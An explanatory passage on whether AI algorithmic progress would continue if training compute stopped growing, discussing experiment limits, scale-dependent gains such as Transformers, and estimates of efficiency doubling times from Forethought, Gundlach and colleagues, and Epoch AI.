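If new ideas don't depend on computing, algorithmic progress would continue at a pace that depends on the number of researchers and how quickly improvements get harder to find. If experiments are the main limit, progress would also continue, but more slowly than before, because researchers could no longer run more experiments each year to offset the growing difficulty. In this case, a limit on only the largest training run would matter less, since developers could still run more small experiments.

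The outlook is worse if most gains depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, would stop growing as soon as training runs stopped getting larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms increase capability only up to a limit set by the computing power used for training. Even a sudden improvement in algorithms, perhaps from automated research, would then have little effect until developers had enough computing power to use it.

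Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much more slowly efficiency improves when computing is held constant. It estimated that efficiency doubled every 7 months when computing grew, but every 13 months when computing stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the progress at constant computing came from a single change, the switch to Transformers. Forethought calculated the 13 months by spreading the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025. Using Gundlach's dates of 2012 to 2023 would give about 18 months.

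Forethought also gives a reason why progress at constant computing might be faster than in the past. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm useful, many of these might still be undiscovered if computing stopped growing at a much higher level. Past progress at 10^18 operations would then be a poor guide to progress at that level.

Recent experience doesn't fit the strongest version of scale dependence. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But if developers produced some of that data with larger models, the training figures omit some of the compute behind the improvement.
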